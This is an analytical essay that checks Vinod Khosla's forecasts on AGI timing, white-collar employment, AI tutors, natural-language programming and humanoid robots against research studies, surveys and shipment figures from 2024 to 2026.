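Two founders of the AI company DeepMind expect AGI slightly before Khosla's 2030 date. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years, which means late 2028 to late 2029. Hassabis sets a higher bar than Khosla because he requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. In November, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Khosla's 2030 date is close to these forecasts, though his 2049 date would look very cautious beside them. He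 also includes jobs that need a body, which makes his forecast harder to meet than one about thinking alone.

### How far AI had come by late 2026

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, without help. In March, the figure was 23%. If it kept rising at that pace, it would pass 80% in about ten months, more than two years ahead of Khosla's date.

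A straight-line projection is crude, though. Staff choose which tasks to hand over, and the agents' success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Many valuable projects also last far longer than four hours. And OpenAI has a strong incentive to make its agents good at this job, so progress may be slower in fields such as accounting and structural engineering. The cost is a problem for Khosla's other claim, that expertise will be almost free. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which is over half a million dollars in a working year.

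In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. They asked AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This matters for Khosla's 80% figure because, if the fifth of a job that AI can't do is deciding what is worth doing and noticing when it has gone wrong, an employer can't simply drop the person and have AI do the rest.

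Employment has changed much less than AI's capabilities. Rogelberg reports that in an early 2026 survey of thousands of executives, 90% said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% through 2029, which implies about 0.6% less labour. Executives may be poor forecasters, but their answers about past employment are more reliable because they know whom they have hired.

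Later evidence points to an effect on people starting their careers. *No Widespread Displacement*, an August 2026 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In November, Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* described a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from companies hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

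AI may not be the main cause. The report lists it only as a possible cause, and a pre-pandemic trend is an unreliable baseline. Even if AI explained all 1.5 million missing jobs, that would be about 1% of American employment. But the pattern fits what Khosla wrote in 2024 fairly well. He said that white-collar jobs "might be the first to go" and that most people would notice little for five years. He also said AI would begin as an intern, and companies that use it that way need fewer human interns.

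### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor and colleagues agree with Khosla that AI will transform society and keep improving quickly. Unlike him, they think the effects will arrive at a pace set more by how fast people and organisations change than by the technology. A new drug, for example, still has to go through years of clinical trials, however quickly AI designs it. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the general idea in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk published in 2026, Narayanan concluded that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of a job, although jobs will change radically.

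Khosla concedes much of this. He wrote in 2024 that adoption "may be substantially slower" than the technology allows because people resist change, and that buyers may prefer things made by humans even when the AI version is better. He told Fortune that colleges will outlast their usefulness because "people like institutions". At the Washington conference he called politics the "single biggest danger to AI adoption", citing a New York bill to ban AI from giving medical or legal advice.

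His revised dates also imply this. In 2024 he expected that in about 25 years AI would be able to do most work and the world would reach abundance. He has since brought the first date forward by 19 years and the second by only about nine, which leaves a decade for the world to catch up with what AI can do. According to Lichtenberg, Khosla told a Stanford audience to expect five years of productivity gains and cost cutting before a "deflationary decade".

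Khosla's main disagreement with Kapoor and colleagues is over who has to change. They want to reform existing institutions, which is slow, while he expects new companies to bypass those institutions. He told the podcast that Fortune 500 companies would die off faster in the 2030s than ever before, and that "somebody new will reinvent this". That can work in retail or software, where a start-up needs only customers. It is much harder in medicine, law or schooling, which are among the fields where he expects AI to do the most good, because a newcomer there also needs a licence, an insurer or a government's approval.

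## What has come of his forecasts about tutors, programmers and household robots?

Khosla's forecasts about tutors, programmers and robots should face fewer obstacles than his medical ones, because a family can use an AI tutor, write software at home or buy a robot without asking a licensing board or an insurer. All three forecasts were also very large in scale. He predicted AI tutors for every child, a billion programmers and a billion robots.

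### A tutor for every child

*Will We Need Teachers or Algorithms?* (Khosla, 2012), the third part of Khosla's January 2012 TechCrunch series, covers education, mainly high school. In it, he asked whether schools and clinics could manage without the usual kind of teacher and doctor "within a decade or two or three". The longest of those periods ends in 2042, and he added that timing "is always far off".

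The article's only other long-range date concerns CK-12, a non-profit that publishes free teaching materials. Khosla imagined "CK12 version 9.0 in ten years" being ten times as compelling as a game from Zynga, the company behind FarmVille. By January 2022, nothing in education held children's attention that strongly.

Khosla thought medicine might need fewer doctors, but he saw "a major role" for teachers outside the top 20%, as mentors and coaches. He didn't predict that teachers would lose their jobs, so the number still working isn't evidence against his forecast.

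In his look back on X, Khosla dated his forecast of a personal AI tutor for every child to 2018. The slides for *Reinventing Societal Infrastructure with Technology* (Khosla, 2019), on his firm's website, have a file name dated August 2018 and a title page dated August 2019. They list "AI tutors" for 2050 among "too many opportunities to talk about", next to robots for elder care. The slides don't mention every child, though he may have done so in the talk. In 2024 he told the TED conference that every child can have a free tutor, and in January 2026 he put this on his list for 2050.

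His evidence is Flexi, CK-12's AI tutor. According to The American Bazaar, he said it was free, worked in over 300 languages and dialects and had millions of monthly users. His wife, Neeru Khosla, co-founded CK-12, and Turing Post says they both support it. He referred to "my wife's CK12.org" in 2012, but The American Bazaar's account of the thread doesn't mention the family connection. CK-12 is a non-profit, so he doesn't stand to make money from it, but he is still evaluating his family's project.

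The figures also vary. Business Today (2026) reported from a summit in India that CK-12's tutors had reached about 400 million students worldwide. It quoted Khosla saying that 4 million students in India had benefited and that more than 12 million had used the tutor "constantly". Both of his figures can be right only if most of the constant users did not benefit. Even 12 million is only about 5% of India's schoolchildren.

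A child with a phone and an internet connection can now get patient, competent help with almost any school subject, free or nearly free. The capability forecast has come true about 24 years early. About a quarter of the world's people are still offline, but access is much closer to universal than it was in 2018.

### Do children learn more?

Many children who have an AI tutor ignore it. Sal Khan, founder of the free online school Khan Academy, predicted a revolution when he launched his AI tutor, Khanmigo, in 2023. In *Why Sal Khan’s AI revolution hasn’t happened yet, according to Sal Khan*, Barnum (2026) quotes him as saying that for many students "it was a non-event", because they hardly used it. Khan compared Khanmigo to a teacher who sits at the back of the room and waits for students to ask for help.

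In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues had 194 Harvard physics students take one lesson in class and another at home with a carefully designed AI tutor. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The result may not hold for other students, because Harvard students are unusually good at working alone.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial that Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi ran with 165 pupils in British secondary schools. Human tutors checked each message before the AI sent it. Pupils who had this help solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had a human tutor alone. The difference and the trial were both small, but even matching a human tutor would be a good result for something so cheap.

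A badly designed AI tutor can harm learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues followed nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students as they practised maths. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, and students with a version that gave hints instead of answers scored 127% higher. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, and the hint group scored about the same as those who had practised without it.

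All three trials used older models, so a tutor built on a current model may teach better. But in each trial, someone had arranged for the students to sit down and work, which is what Khan found missing.

Khosla saw this problem in 2012. He wanted points, stars and badges to keep students interested, and he admitted that nearly all attempts to use technology in education had so far failed. In his later forecasts, he mostly promises access and leaves out motivation. Khan, by contrast, has changed his product. He writes in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that it now prompts students to explain how they reached an answer and leaves teachers free to encourage discouraged students. This is very close to the division of labour Khosla described in 2012.

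The two Texas schools "powered by AI teachers" in Khosla's thread probably include Alpha School, a private school in Austin. Its pupils study academic subjects with AI software for two hours a day. An adult "guide" helps them with practical skills for the rest of the day, according to The New York Times' *A.I.-Driven Education* (2025). In *The School That Replaces Teachers With AI*, the Slashdot contributor theodp repeats a claim that its pupils test in the top 0.1% nationally.

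That figure is weak evidence about AI. Parents who choose an unusual private school differ from other parents, and Alpha also rewards children for finishing their work, so the rewards and the guides may matter more than the software. Critics also doubt that the children are thriving. NEPC's *The Broken Record* cites reports in Wired and 404 Media of miserable pupils clicking through repetitive exercises, and predicts that AI tutoring will fail as earlier teaching machines did. That prediction seems too strong, because earlier teaching machines couldn't hold a conversation. Still, Khosla used two schools to support his 2012 forecast that AI would replace "much of what teachers do", and two schools, however good, can't show that it has.

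### A billion programmers

In his September 2024 essay, Khosla wrote that people would "soon" be able to program in natural language, "creating nearly a billion programmers". He repeated the forecast in January 2026, this time predicting a billion or more programmers by 2050.

Someone who has never written code can already describe a simple app in plain English and get one that works. It is harder to establish how many people do this. When Khosla admitted that "we aren't there yet", he said Replit had over 40 million users, which is about 4% of a billion. Reaching a billion by 2049 would take growth of only about 14% a year.

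But a Replit user may not be a programmer. Replit was projecting $1 billion in revenue for the following year, or $25 for each of its 40 million users, which suggests that most of them pay nothing and that many signed up and left.

The forecast may already be close to true if a programmer is anyone whose request leads a machine to write code, because a chatbot often writes and runs a short program to answer a question about a spreadsheet. In Khosla's March 2026 interview with Fortune, the interviewer put OpenAI's active users at about 800 million. Most of them weren't trying to program, though. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that only 4.2% of messages concerned programming.

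A reasonable test would count people who, in the past year, described a program they wanted and then used the result more than once. This excludes the spreadsheet question but includes a shopkeeper who builds a stock tracker. Khosla may have a looser definition in mind, since he put "programming" in quotation marks when he restated the forecast, as Business Today reported. His forecast is almost certain to come true under the looser definition and has a good chance under the stricter one.

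### A million robots, then a billion

Khosla has forecast a billion bipedal robots since at least 2023. Bhat's *The early backer of OpenAI predicts there will be a billion bipedal* quoted him as saying it would take 20 years, while IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Investor Predicts There Will Be A Billion Bipedal Robots* gave 25 years. He has since offered several other dates.

| Made | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
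| September 2024 | A million bipedal robots, then a billion | 2034, then 2049 |
| July 2025 (reported) | Almost everybody has a humanoid at home | 2030s |
| January 2026 | A billion "bipedal (and other)" robots | 2050 |
| March 2026 (paraphrased) | A billion bipedal robots | About 2036 |

The last row comes from Rogelberg, but its claim does not appear in the transcript, which Fortune edited for length before publishing. Khosla had given the year 2050 only two months earlier, so the claim may be a misunderstanding.

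The 2024 version is the easiest to check. Going from a million robots to a billion in 15 years would require growth of about 58% a year, or a doubling every 18 months. At that steady rate, the total would pass 10 million in 2039 and 100 million in 2044. Manufacturers would add about 370 million robots in the final year, roughly four times the number of cars and trucks now built annually. Khosla did say that robotics could become a larger industry than cars.

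Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots exist. For the first half of 2026, one research firm counted 19,100 shipments and another, Counterpoint, counted over 22,000, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that a third firm, IDC, counted nearly 25,000, up 432% on a year earlier, which implies about 4,700 in the first half of 2025. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a count of over 40,000 from China alone by a Chinese industry body, which has an interest in a high number.

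Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2026 by the end of September, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. Shipments would then need to grow by less than 20% a year for the cumulative total to pass a million by September 2034. IDC expects much faster growth, to over 750,000 units by 2030. On numbers alone, Khosla's forecast for 2034 looks too cautious.

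Professional forecasters have been too cautious as well. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's 2026 humanoid robot shipments from 28,000 to 50,000, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026).

However, Khosla also wrote that the robots would be doing "a wide range of tasks including fine manipulation", and few of today's robots do. A million robots in 2034 would not fulfil his forecast if they could only dance. The industry's counts also seem to include some robots that roll on wheels, which aren't bipedal.

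### A humanoid in every home?

Lutz quotes a much bolder forecast from 2025, in which Khosla said that "almost everybody in the 2030s will have a humanoid robot at home". This contradicts the forecast he had made less than a year earlier, in 2024, which implies about 10 million robots worldwide by the end of 2039. Khosla didn't say which countries he meant in 2025. If he meant only the United States, putting one in nine in ten households by the end of 2039 would take about 120 million robots. If he meant everyone on Earth, the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 200.

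He had become bolder about physical work in general. In the 2024 essay he put robots five to ten years behind software, but in slides from May 2025 on the Khosla Ventures website he expected both in about 2030. He listed farm work and shop work among the jobs for robots, and predicted that robots would clean, cook and babysit for less than the monthly cost of a car.

The price of humanoid robots is close to Khosla's forecast, but their use for housework is not. IDC's average price fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year, which comes to $500 a month over five years, before interest. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) reports that over 60% of shipments in early 2026 went to entertainment, education, research and data collection, 19% to guiding visitors and shoppers, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, leaving at most 3% for everything else,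 including homes. UBTech, one of the larger makers, has launched a consumer brand, but it sells robots for companionship, education and entertainment rather than chores.

Humanoids do more unaided work in factories, where the task and the surroundings stay the same. AgiBot, the largest maker, has robots working on production lines for electronics and car parts. Kitchens are much harder because every home is different. A robot that performs 100 actions to make dinner and gets 99% of them right will still make one mistake per meal on average, and there is no technician at home to correct the mistake.

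Lutz reports that Khosla considers intelligence, not hardware, the main bottleneck. He has held a version of this view since at least 2019, when he looked forward in his slides to the "revenge of shitty robots", meaning cheap, imprecise machines that AI makes useful. The sales figures support him to some extent. Manufacturers can evidently build robot bodies by the tens of thousands, and many customers buy them to collect data to train better software.

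A more direct test is to have a person control the robot. In October 2025 Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO, a home humanoid that the company 1X was offering for $20,000, or $499 a month. A person wearing a headset controlled it from another room. NEO managed the chores, so its body was good enough to do them, though it couldn't do them alone. But it took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and about five minutes to put three things in the dishwasher. Remote control is clumsy, and NEO has probably improved since. Even so, the test suggests that Khosla is only partly right, and that the robot would still be rather slow at housework with better software.

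The robots that end up in most homes may not be humanoid. Kyle Vogt, who founded the self-driving car company Cruise and now runs a home-robot start-up, expects most robots to be specialised, according to Podfriend. He also thinks robots will be cooking steaks in less than five years. Khosla expects home robots to start with a narrow task, such as cooking. If a pair of arms above the stove did that job, robots would be making dinner as he expected, but his forecast about humanoids would be wrong.

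Khosla's timetable depends on a breakthrough that he said in 2024 he expected within two to five years, according to Kini AI Update's *Robotics Will Have Its AI Moment Next!*. Ethan Choi, a partner at his firm, predicted a "GPT-3 moment" for robotics in 2026, meaning a basic advance but not yet a consumer hit, according to Stocktwits. OpenAI released ChatGPT two and a half years after GPT-3, which came out in 2020, so a similar gap would put the consumer hit in 2028 or 2029. Smartphones took about ten years after the first iPhone to reach three-quarters of American adults. If home robots spread as quickly, despite costing far more, they would have to be useful by about 2029 to be in most American homes by the end of the 2030s.
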